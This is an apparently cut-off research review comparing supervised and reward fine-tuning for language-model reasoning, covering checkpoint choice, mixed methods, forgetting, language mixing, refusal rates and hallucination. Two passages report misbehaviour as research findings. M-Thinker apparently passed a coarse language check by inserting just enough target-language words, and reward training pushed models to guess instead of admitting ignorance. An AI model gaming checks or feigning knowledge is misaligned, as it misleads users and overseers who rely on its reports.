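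The table shows the method's lead over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in percentage points, averaged over six mathematics tests. Reward fine-tuning used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Model | Success per attempt, before → after | Success over several attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.3 → 0.4 | 2.9 → 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.4 → 2.3 | 0.3 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.2 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 2.5 |

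The leads are mostly small, but none disappeared. The method also had the best final averages on six tests outside mathematics. In the same experiments, however, another method, which reweights the supervised examples, began slightly ahead of ordinary supervised fine-tuning in success per attempt on the two larger models and ended behind it on both.

### Early or late checkpoints?

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early checkpoints can be better starting points for reward fine-tuning. It cites *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), but that paper recommends continuing supervised training until the loss on held-out examples levels off.

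Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on up to 889,000 worked solutions. With the full dataset, ten times as much supervised training raised the estimated final score, extrapolated to unlimited reward training, from 80.7 to 84.0. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern in measured scores, reaching at best 70.4 from a late checkpoint and 65.5 from an early one. On a set of 102,000 easier solutions, however, the estimated final score dropped sharply when training continued until the held-out loss was more than 10% above its minimum.

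Much of the apparent disagreement arises because "late" checkpoints had been trained for different lengths in different studies. Ding and colleagues' best late checkpoint still had close to the lowest held-out loss. Liu and colleagues' model had seen every example 32 times, and its training loss was almost zero, which suggests memorisation. Kang and colleagues found that repeated passes over the data eventually raised held-out loss, and that models with higher held-out loss gained less from GRPO. A large dataset allows longer training before held-out loss rises.

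Whether supervised training helps also depends on the model. Ding and colleagues' small Llama model scored only 3.0 with reward training alone, so it needed the supervised stage. But in Kang and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen3 model's final score fell as supervised training continued, even though that training had raised its score far above the original model's. Yu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in models that reason about images, where supervised fine-tuning helps reward training mainly when the original model is weak.

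But a model's strength depends on the task. On one set of logic puzzles, Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 15.0% with GRPO alone and 53.3% with supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. It may have started out much weaker at these puzzles than Qwen3 models are at mathematics. Since the studies also differ in data and training methods, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of model.

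### What to measure before reward training

The most useful measurement is success over several attempts, usually called Pass@k. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $m$ are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a success rate of only 1.6%, but its Pass@64 is 69%. Reward training can reinforce correct answers on such a problem if it samples enough responses.

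Kang and colleagues tested how well Pass@64 ranks checkpoints by their score after GRPO. When they varied the number of examples and passes, the rank correlation was 0.95 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for success per attempt. When they varied the choice of training examples, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70. Held-out loss did about as well as Pass@64 in the first comparison, but it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of data.

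Pass@k is less dependable for comparing different supervised losses. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking by pass@k didn't always match the ranking after reward training. For a more reliable forecast, Kang and colleagues suggest running reward training from a few checkpoints and using the results to calibrate predictions for the rest.

Entropy is easier to measure and can show that a policy has become too narrow, but higher entropy isn't always better. Liu and colleagues' least trained checkpoint had the highest entropy, 0.281, but the lowest success on MATH-500, both per attempt and over many attempts.

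Neither Pass@k nor entropy measures how varied the correct solutions are. A model that always solves a problem with the same algebra can have the same Pass@k as one that sometimes uses geometry, and rewording a single argument can raise entropy. Counting the distinct methods among the correct solutions would reveal the difference. For a robot, one can compare the successful movements it samples. Kang et al. and Liu et al. measured success over many attempts but didn't count methods, so their results don't show how well such a count would predict the outcome of reward training.

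## Should language models mix supervised and reward training or run them in sequence?

For teaching a language model to solve mathematics problems, the evidence now favours supervised fine-tuning followed by reward fine-tuning over mixing the two. Several teams reported in 2025 that mixed methods did better, but Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs and poor settings had weakened the supervised training in those comparisons. With these problems fixed, the sequence scored higher on mathematics than all five mixed methods they examined. Mixing could still improve results after a well-trained supervised stage, but none of the five teams tried this.

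### The case for mixing

In the sequential recipe, the model first learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. It then attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and GRPO makes the correct attempts more likely. The second stage has no supervised loss.

One argument for adding supervision to reward training is that rewards are sparse on hard problems, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a hard set of problems with reward alone, and the model's reward collapsed to zero.

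*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on 1,000 questions, sorted by how often the original model solved them in eight attempts. Reward training helped more with questions the model had solved at least three times. Supervised training helped more with those it had never solved, but also made the model fail some questions it had previously answered correctly. This suggests choosing the kind of training according to how often the model already solves a question.

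Another argument is that supervision in the sequential recipe ends too early. In *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the model explores without guidance after the supervised stage, so the early benefit of supervision fades. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) switched to reward training after 350 supervised steps and saw performance drop temporarily. They suggest that the model was forgetting what it had just learned.

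### Expert answers among the model's own

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, gives GRPO eight responses to compare for each problem, seven from the model and one from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Each response gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \bar R$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar R$ is the average over all eight. The expert's answer is always correct because Yan and colleagues filtered out the wrong ones. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the expert's answer has an advantage of 7/8. If six succeed, its advantage is only 1/8, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. Imitation therefore fades on each problem as the model learns to solve it.

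The expert's tokens also need an importance weight. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability of each token to 1, as the earlier method that replayed a demonstration inside PPO did, so the weight is the model's own probability, $\pi$. To keep unlikely tokens from counting too little, they replace $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, which changes the weight on the gradient of the token's log-probability to

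$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

Before the change, a token with a probability of 90% has 90 times the weight of one with a probability of 1%. Afterwards, their weights are nearly equal, at 0.090 and 0.083. Without the change, LUFFY's early lead over ordinary reward training disappeared as training went on.

Prefix-RFT, the method in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), gives the model only the beginning of the expert's answer. The model completes this opening in one of the eight responses in each group. If the completed answer receives a higher reward than the group's average, both the opening and the continuation become more likely. The openings are long at first, and shorter ones appear as training continues.

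An expert's tokens are often improbable under the current model, so training on them can produce much larger gradients than training on the model's own tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore train on only the 20% of tokens in the expert's opening about which the model is most uncertain. When they trained on 80%, the model quickly matched the length of the expert's answers without a matching gain in accuracy. But when they used the opening only as a hint, without training on it, performance fell to about the level of ordinary reward training.

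### Switching between the losses

Ma and colleagues' method, ReLIFT, trains mostly on reward. When the model fails a question on every attempt, ReLIFT adds a correct expert solution to a buffer. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the model takes one supervised step on it, then returns to reward training. ReLIFT used 8,640 demonstrations from a dataset of about 46,000.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, choose the loss separately for each question. Their method, HPT, lets the model make eight attempts and calculates its success rate $P$:

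$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\mathrm{SFT}} & \text{if } P \le c \\ L_{\mathrm{RL}} & \text{if } P > c \end{cases}$$

For Qwen models, the threshold $c$ was zero, so the model imitated the expert only after failing all eight attempts. For the weaker Llama model, the threshold was 2/8. On the MATH-500 test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with HPT solved 58 problems that the GRPO-trained version missed, and missed 15 that the GRPO-trained version solved.

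### Both losses in every batch

Fu and colleagues' method, SRFT, uses supervised and reward losses together in every batch. With $D$ as the set of expert answers, its total loss is

$$\begin{aligned} L ={}& 0.5\,e^{-H}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\hat A\right] \\ &+ 0.1\,e^{H}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right] \end{aligned}$$

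The first term is the usual supervised loss. The second is a reward loss on the expert's tokens, similar to LUFFY's but without the adjustment for unlikely tokens. The last two terms make the model's own correct answers, $y^+$, more likely and its wrong answers, $y^-$, less likely. $H$ is the entropy of the model's choices and is held constant when computing the gradient.

At an entropy of 0.2, imitating the expert has a weight of 0.41 and repeating the model's own successes has a weight of 0.12. At an entropy of 1.5, these weights are 0.11 and 0.45. Lowering the imitation weight when entropy is high is meant to stop poorly matched demonstrations from disrupting an uncertain model. Reducing the weight on the model's own successes as entropy falls should also slow the loss of variety.

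Fu and colleagues tested the adaptive weights by fixing each at 1. The average score on five mathematics tests fell from 59.1 to 55.1 with a fixed supervised weight, and to 56.2 with a fixed weight on the model's successes. But the adaptive supervised weight cannot exceed 0.5, so fixing it at 1 at least doubled it. The drop to 55.1 may therefore have happened because the supervised loss was too strong, rather than because its weight needed to adapt. A constant weight such as 0.3 would have been a fairer comparison.

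### A fixed sum can do worse than reward alone

Simply adding a supervised loss to the reward objective often makes performance worse. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the average on six mathematics tests from 45.5 to 40.1. Chen and colleagues also found that a fixed-weight sum did worse than reward training alone on all three models they tested. But in a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues found that an unweighted sum did better than reward training alone. The results may depend on the relative scale of the two losses, which equal weights do not control.

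Lv and colleagues argue that supervised and reward training have no intrinsic conflict because both can be part of one objective, expected reward minus a penalty for diverging from the demonstrator. Both do fit in one objective, but its two terms can still push the model in opposite directions, as they do in the joint losses of control tasks.

Chen and colleagues' own method, BRIDGE, tries to learn which supervision helps. It adds a small LoRA module with weights $w$ to a model with weights $\theta$, and updates the two differently. The main weights follow a fixed mixture of the supervised and reward gradients. The module is trained to increase

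$$(1-\lambda)\,J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta,w) + \lambda\left[J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta,w) - J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\right]$$

where $J_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the log-likelihood of the expert's solutions, $J_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the reward objective and $\hat\theta$ is a second set of main weights that learns from reward alone. The bracket is the gain in reward from combining supervision with reward training. The module therefore learns changes that make the supervision useful for earning reward, as well as changes that help the model imitate the expert.

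The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Reward alone | Supervised, then reward | Fixed sum | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 32.2 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 21.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 42.9 | 45.5 | 40.1 | 49.9 |

Switching off the module's update on the 8-billion-parameter model lowered BRIDGE's score to 40.3, about the same as the fixed sum. When a fifth of the rewards were randomly wrong, BRIDGE's score with the smaller Qwen model fell only to 32.9, while the score for reward training alone fell to 13.9. Chen and colleagues don't report a score with these faulty rewards for running supervised and reward training in sequence.

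BRIDGE's lead over the sequence is less secure than it appears from the averages. On Qwen3, 3.5 points of its 4.4-point lead come from one test, AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions. A limit on response length may also have lowered the sequence's scores. With the smaller Qwen model, responses were extremely long when the sequence's reward training began, but the limit was about 4,000 tokens, half of what Limozin and colleagues allowed in their tests.

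### Two bugs in the baselines

Limozin and colleagues found the more serious bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. To save memory, engineers often split a batch into micro-batches, add up their gradients and update the weights on the CPU. Since September 2024, DeepSpeed had passed on only the first micro-batch's gradient in this configuration. With eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the update, yet training continued without an error message.

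The other bug was that training frameworks averaged the loss over the tokens in each mini-batch, then averaged those results, although mini-batches contain different numbers of tokens. If one has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the smaller one counts five times as much as it should.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together in OpenRLHF, the framework that Yan and colleagues had used for supervised training. With both bugs, the supervised model averaged 48.3 on five mathematics tests and one general test. The average rose to 49.1 when they fixed only the averaging bug, 53.4 when they fixed only the DeepSpeed bug, and 54.0 when they fixed both. An independent framework, verl, gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the corrected version works.

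The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the main bug weakened only the baselines. Huang and colleagues had reused Yan and colleagues' baselines. The bugs probably also affected the studies by Ma and colleagues, who used another affected framework, and by Lv and colleagues, but neither study described its settings in enough detail to confirm this. Fu and colleagues' baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced it, it scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 when they used the higher rate and Yan and colleagues' other settings.

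### The corrected comparison

The next table compares the corrected sequence with the five mixed methods. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves, and the results for the other three come from the original papers. The general tests cover science and other academic subjects.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, general tests | Llama 3.1, 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
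| Supervised only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Supervised, then reward | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

On Qwen, the sequence beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points in mathematics. LUFFY scored lower in the new run than the 50.1 its developers had reported, but even 50.1 is below the score of the corrected supervised stage alone. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, but they averaged the sequence's score over three runs, which varied by a few tenths of a point.

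The gap on Llama was 22.2 points. Llama had seen less mathematics in its original training, so it had more to learn from the demonstrations. After the supervised stage, it solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of reward training. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it never reached 30% in 500 steps. Sparse rewards are therefore a good reason to use supervision, but here they favour finishing the supervised stage before reward training. Three of the mixed results on Llama came from papers that used a simpler prompt format, but this can't explain the low scores of the two methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves.

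The sequence also needed less computation. With only 50 steps of reward training and a higher learning rate, it scored 55.6 on Qwen, using a little over half as much computation as LUFFY and about 40% as much as ReLIFT. However, it may have used each demonstration more often. In Yan and colleagues' original comparison, the sequence used 135,000 supervised examples, counting repeats, and LUFFY used 64,000. The result supports using the sequence in practice but doesn't isolate the effect of training order.

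SRFT's lead on the general tests is an exception, but it comes from Fu and colleagues' own results. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version of SRFT because the official code was not public. Their version scored 80.5 and 36.8 on two of the three general tests, below the corrected sequence's 84.0 and 40.6. Chen and colleagues' version did worse than reward training alone on all three of their models. Either version may have missed an important detail, but SRFT's advantage still needs an independent test.

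The correction removes the main evidence that these mixed methods beat training in sequence. It doesn't establish that training in sequence is best in general, because Limozin and colleagues trained on one mathematics dataset and used two base models from 2024. In a later survey, Yu and colleagues still present mixing as a way to avoid both the limits of imitation and the instability of reward training.

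### When reward training alone wins

Supervised training can also make a model worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered the mathematics score from 20.7 to 18.3. Reward training then raised the score to 18.9, while reward training applied directly to the original model raised it to 21.8. The DeepSpeed bug shouldn't be the cause, because Chen and colleagues say they trained all their models in verl.

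Huang and colleagues' supervised stage did far more damage in a programming experiment, where it cut a small Qwen3 model's success on the MBPP+ test from 35.9% to 6.3%. Reward training then raised it to 50.0%, but reward training alone reached 61.3% and Prefix-RFT reached 64.0%. They had reused their mathematics recipe, and such a large fall suggests that it didn't suit this model or these demonstrations. The result is therefore better evidence against that supervised stage than against sequential training.

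In both cases, the model was worse after supervised training than before it. Engineers can easily check for this before starting reward training, but a good supervised score doesn't guarantee a good checkpoint.

Comparisons of mixed and sequential training also need to test subjects outside the training data. On Yan and colleagues' general tests, the uncorrected sequence averaged 44.8, far below the 57.3 of reward training alone, but the corrected sequence reached 59.9, so much of the apparent damage came from faulty training. That may not always be the case. When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on mathematics, the sequence lowered its average on code and science from 32.6 to 24.8, while reward training alone raised it to 35.4.

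### How much of the expert's reasoning remains?

The corrected comparison measures whether the model's answers are correct, but not whether it still reasons like its demonstrator. The only hint about its reasoning is the length of its responses. After learning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the Qwen model wrote about 5,000 tokens per response, and reward training gradually reduced this to 3,700. Limozin and colleagues think the model dropped unnecessary words, but it could also have dropped some of the checks and alternative approaches in the demonstrations.

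Fu and colleagues compared models by the probabilities each gave to the same text. When reward training followed supervised training, it moved the model back towards the original model while its score rose. This suggests that reward training undid some of the supervised changes.

Huang and colleagues measured the average supervised loss on the expert's solutions, which is lower when a model finds them more probable. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reward training alone raised this loss from 0.67 to 0.81, while Prefix-RFT ended at 0.45 and supervised training at 0.35. These losses mean typical token probabilities of about 44% after reward training alone, 64% after Prefix-RFT and 70% after supervised training. Prefix-RFT therefore kept the model much closer to the expert than reward training alone did. Huang and colleagues didn't report this measure for supervised training followed by reward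 training, so we can't tell whether mixing the two or running them in sequence keeps more of the expert's reasoning.

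## What does reward training leave of a language model's supervised behaviour?

Reward training tends to strengthen demonstrated behaviour that increases a language model's reward and weaken behaviour that reduces it. Behaviour that doesn't affect the reward may survive, but nothing in the reward prevents its loss. On-policy training usually keeps a model closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning on the same task does, which limits the damage to general abilities. It can still remove a specific habit, such as reasoning in a single language or admitting ignorance.

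### How far does on-policy training move a model?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget when they learn a new task from reward versus from examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they gave the language model six general tests, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming, and had the robot open and close drawers.

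A model that learns little also forgets little, so one study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. With reward training, scores on the old tests stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, the old scores fell as the new skill improved, and in mathematics even a small gain in the new skill brought a sharp drop.

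Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in a toy task, ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost. The best predictor of this loss was the divergence from the original network, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, measured only on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, divergence explained 71%.

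Learning from its own attempts steers a model towards solutions close to its existing behaviour. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by geometry in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Discarding the failures leaves 75% algebra and 25% geometry. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest divergence from the original model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log(1/0.4) = 0.92$. Supervised training on geometric solutions alone would lead to a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient training ends at the closest successful policy the network can represent.

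Unlike supervised training, reward training also discourages wrong answers, but this doesn't seem to be what limits forgetting. On the chemistry task, a method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. In the toy task, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reward training when its labels were as close as possible to the original network's answers. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training data lie from the model's existing behaviour.

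These experiments measured abilities the models had before they met the new task. They don't show whether a narrow habit learned from demonstrations survives, because a benchmark average could hide the loss of that habit. Divergence on the training prompts also doesn't always predict forgetting. When Ouyang and colleagues raised InstructGPT's KL penalty a hundredfold, the drops in its reading test scores remained.

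### Undoing the supervised stage

Later reward training can partly restore an ability that supervised fine-tuning has damaged. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tested this with a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test, so a model that had only adapted to the training rule would do badly. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model solved 17.5% of these altered games early in supervised fine-tuning but only 9.0% by the end. Reward training raised this to 15.4%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

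Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used the same game but started reward training from many supervised checkpoints. The two papers share a lead author, so they aren't independent evidence. With the Llama model, reward training restored performance on the altered games only if it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of games under the training rule. Jin and colleagues think reward training needs a balance of successes and failures to learn from. Even within that range, reward training rarely did better than the best early supervised checkpoint.

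They explain the recovery by how each method treats alternative solutions. Several equations may make 24 from the same cards, but the supervised loss raises the probability only of the recorded one. Rewarding any correct equation removes the pressure to reproduce that one. The recovery came with somewhat lower accuracy under the training rule.

They then repeated the experiment with ordinary reasoning data. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions and used DAPO to train them on mathematics problems. The table shows scores on tests outside mathematics.

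| Model and test | Best early checkpoint | End of supervised stage | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| 7B, following instructions | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| 7B, truthfulness | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| 7B, safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| 3B, average of six tests | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| 3B, following instructions | 54.2 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| 3B, truthfulness | 59.9 | 49.4 | 52.9 |
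| 3B, safety | 65.9 | 59.6 | 62.5 |

After reward training, the larger model regained most of its truthfulness score but almost none of its ability to follow instructions. Jin and colleagues picked the early checkpoint for its high average on these tests, which may have been partly luck, so the fall during the supervised stage may look larger than it was, though this doesn't affect the rise after reward training.

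### Behaviour that reward favours, opposes or ignores

Whether reward training keeps or removes a behaviour depends on how the behaviour relates to reward. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if a response $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights the original responses by $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the behaviour's new frequency is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]$. Subtracting its old frequency gives

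$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, use this relation to bound changes in safety. It applies equally to any other behaviour:

- Reward favours a behaviour if responses that show it earn more on average. The covariance is positive, and the behaviour should become more common, even if it was rare in the demonstrations.
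- Reward opposes a behaviour if responses that show it earn less. The behaviour should fade unless the designers change the reward.
- Reward ignores a behaviour if the covariance is zero. Its frequency should stay the same in theory, but updates made for other reasons can shift it, and the reward won't correct the shift. Here a KL penalty or continued supervised training should matter most.

The covariance depends on which responses earn reward, regardless of why they earn it. Training will therefore make the model write more detailed answers even if they are right more often only because the model happens to write them for easy steps. The formula applies only to prompts used in reward training. On other prompts, behaviour changes through interference between shared weights.

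Long reasoning is one behaviour that reward training favours. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models first learned from a mixture of long and short worked answers and were then trained with GRPO. During GRPO, they wrote long answers increasingly often, until they did so consistently. These answers kept the style of the long demonstrations, but the models no longer reproduced the original mixture of long and short answers.

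Faulty reasoning is a supervised behaviour that reward training works against. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic mistakes into worked solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on them. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from none to all, the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts after supervised training fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Reward training with GRPO then raised it to about 60%, regardless of how many solutions had been corrupted.

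The supervised stage still helped, because GRPO alone reached only 35%. Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised training mainly teaches the form of a solution, while reward training finds reasoning that works. Their most striking evidence is that a model first trained on eight three-line sums with wrong answers reached 69.3% after GRPO. But a model first trained on eight sums with right answers reached only 60.9%. Chance may explain part of the difference, since it is hard to see why correct arithmetic would hurt.

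Unlike accuracy, the supervised loss on the demonstrations measures how probable the demonstrated text remains. Huang and colleagues didn't report this loss for the two stages run in sequence.

When a model loses a supervised behaviour during reward training, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was neutral towards that behaviour or discouraged it. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes a tool-using model trained with rewards for correct results. The developers removed extremely long responses from the training batches instead of scoring them zero, so that the model wouldn't learn to stop reasoning too early. Afterwards, the model often failed to follow instructions to be brief, and elaborated on multiple-choice questions instead of just answering. The reward didn't measure brevity, but it may have indirectly favoured longer responses if they were right more often.

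### DeepSeek-R1's readable reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of its reasoning model R1, on reward without any supervised stage. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of long, readable solutions, each ending in a summary. But during reward training for correct answers, R1 often mixed languages again.

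To maintain the single-language reasoning that the demonstrations had taught, the researchers had to add a language-consistency reward to the reward for accuracy. The new reward equalled the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. It slightly lowered the model's performance, but they accepted this because people find single-language reasoning easier to read.

A later experiment suggests that rewarding accuracy alone can discourage single-language reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained first on R1's outputs and then with GRPO and LoRA. On English mathematics problems, language mixing rose from 25% to 100% during GRPO training. Mixed-language responses scored higher than single-language responses to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them. LoRA had helped robot models keep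 skills they weren't practising, but here it didn't preserve a habit that the reward discouraged.

A small difference in accuracy is enough to cause this. Suppose mixed-language responses are right 60% of the time and single-language responses 50%, and the model can change how often it mixes languages but not the accuracy of either kind of response. Mixing then remains more accurate throughout training, so without a KL penalty its probability keeps rising towards 1.

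One method tested in *Think Natively* (2025) can reverse the advantage of mixing languages by giving 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for matching the language of the question. In the example, mixing then earns $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and a single language earns $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$. The bonus favours single-language reasoning only while mixing is less than about 11 percentage points more accurate.

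The accuracy lost by enforcing language consistency varies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model in which an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero and an added consistency term restored it without reducing accuracy. *Think Natively*, which introduced the model M-Thinker, counted an answer as successful only if it was both correct and in the right language. After two rounds of training, M-Thinker's score on this measure was higher than the original models' accuracy in any language.

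However, a consistency reward preserves only what it measures. According to *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), M-Thinker often filled its supposedly single-language reasoning with Chinese and English words. Another part of its reward compared its reasoning with reasoning in a stronger language. The model could apparently do well on both parts of the reward by including just enough of the target language to pass a coarse automatic check.

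The language of the final answer is sometimes more stable than that of the reasoning. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that models mix languages in their reasoning, especially on hard problems, but tend to answer in the language of the question. It suggests this is because training signals usually concern the final answer. But a check for correctness needn't depend on the answer's language. In early training runs described in *Think in English, Answer in Korean*, the model drifted towards answering Korean prompts in English. The developers then added a penalty that reduced the drift.

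### Refusing harmful requests

Mathematics problems contain no harmful requests, so a reward for solving them should not depend on whether a model refuses such requests. Cho and colleagues tested six models before and after reward training on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful prompts. The rate of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points on average. They conclude that this kind of training maintains safety.

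The average hides a difference between the models. These are the rates of harmful responses to the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Reward training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | Mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
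| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | Code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | Mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The large improvements came from a specialised mathematics model that started out harmful. The instruction-tuned models, which had the most safety behaviour to lose, all got slightly worse. Judging by the standard errors, chance could explain the changes in the two 7-billion-parameter cases, but probably not the change in the 32-billion-parameter model. That model showed no clear change on the other four sets of prompts, so the evidence suggests a modest loss on some requests rather than a general collapse.

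Supervised training on reasoning did far more damage. Two models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and were trained on worked solutions gave harmful responses to 27.5% and 50.3% of the BeaverTails prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because the training data differed, but it agrees with Jin and colleagues' experiment, in which supervised training on worked solutions lowered safety scores and reward training on mathematics partly restored them.

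Cho and colleagues also prove that safety can't change if it is statistically independent of success at the rewarded task. They assume that training reaches the ideal policy separately for each prompt, so the proof doesn't cover interference between prompts, which is the most likely way for mathematics training to affect a model's response to a harmful request.

### Admitting ignorance

A model's willingness to admit that it doesn't know is more vulnerable, because many rewards favour guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Training therefore discourages the model from admitting ignorance on questions that have an answer, and this can spread to questions that have none.

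Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this spread in four models. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, with an instruction in each prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including mathematics problems with missing information. All four models gave this reply less often than before the training. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, the rate on one mathematics test fell from 30% to 8%.

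Shi and colleagues remedied this by making the reward favour the behaviour. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know". The table shows how often each model then gave that answer to unanswerable questions.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
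|---|---|---|---|---|
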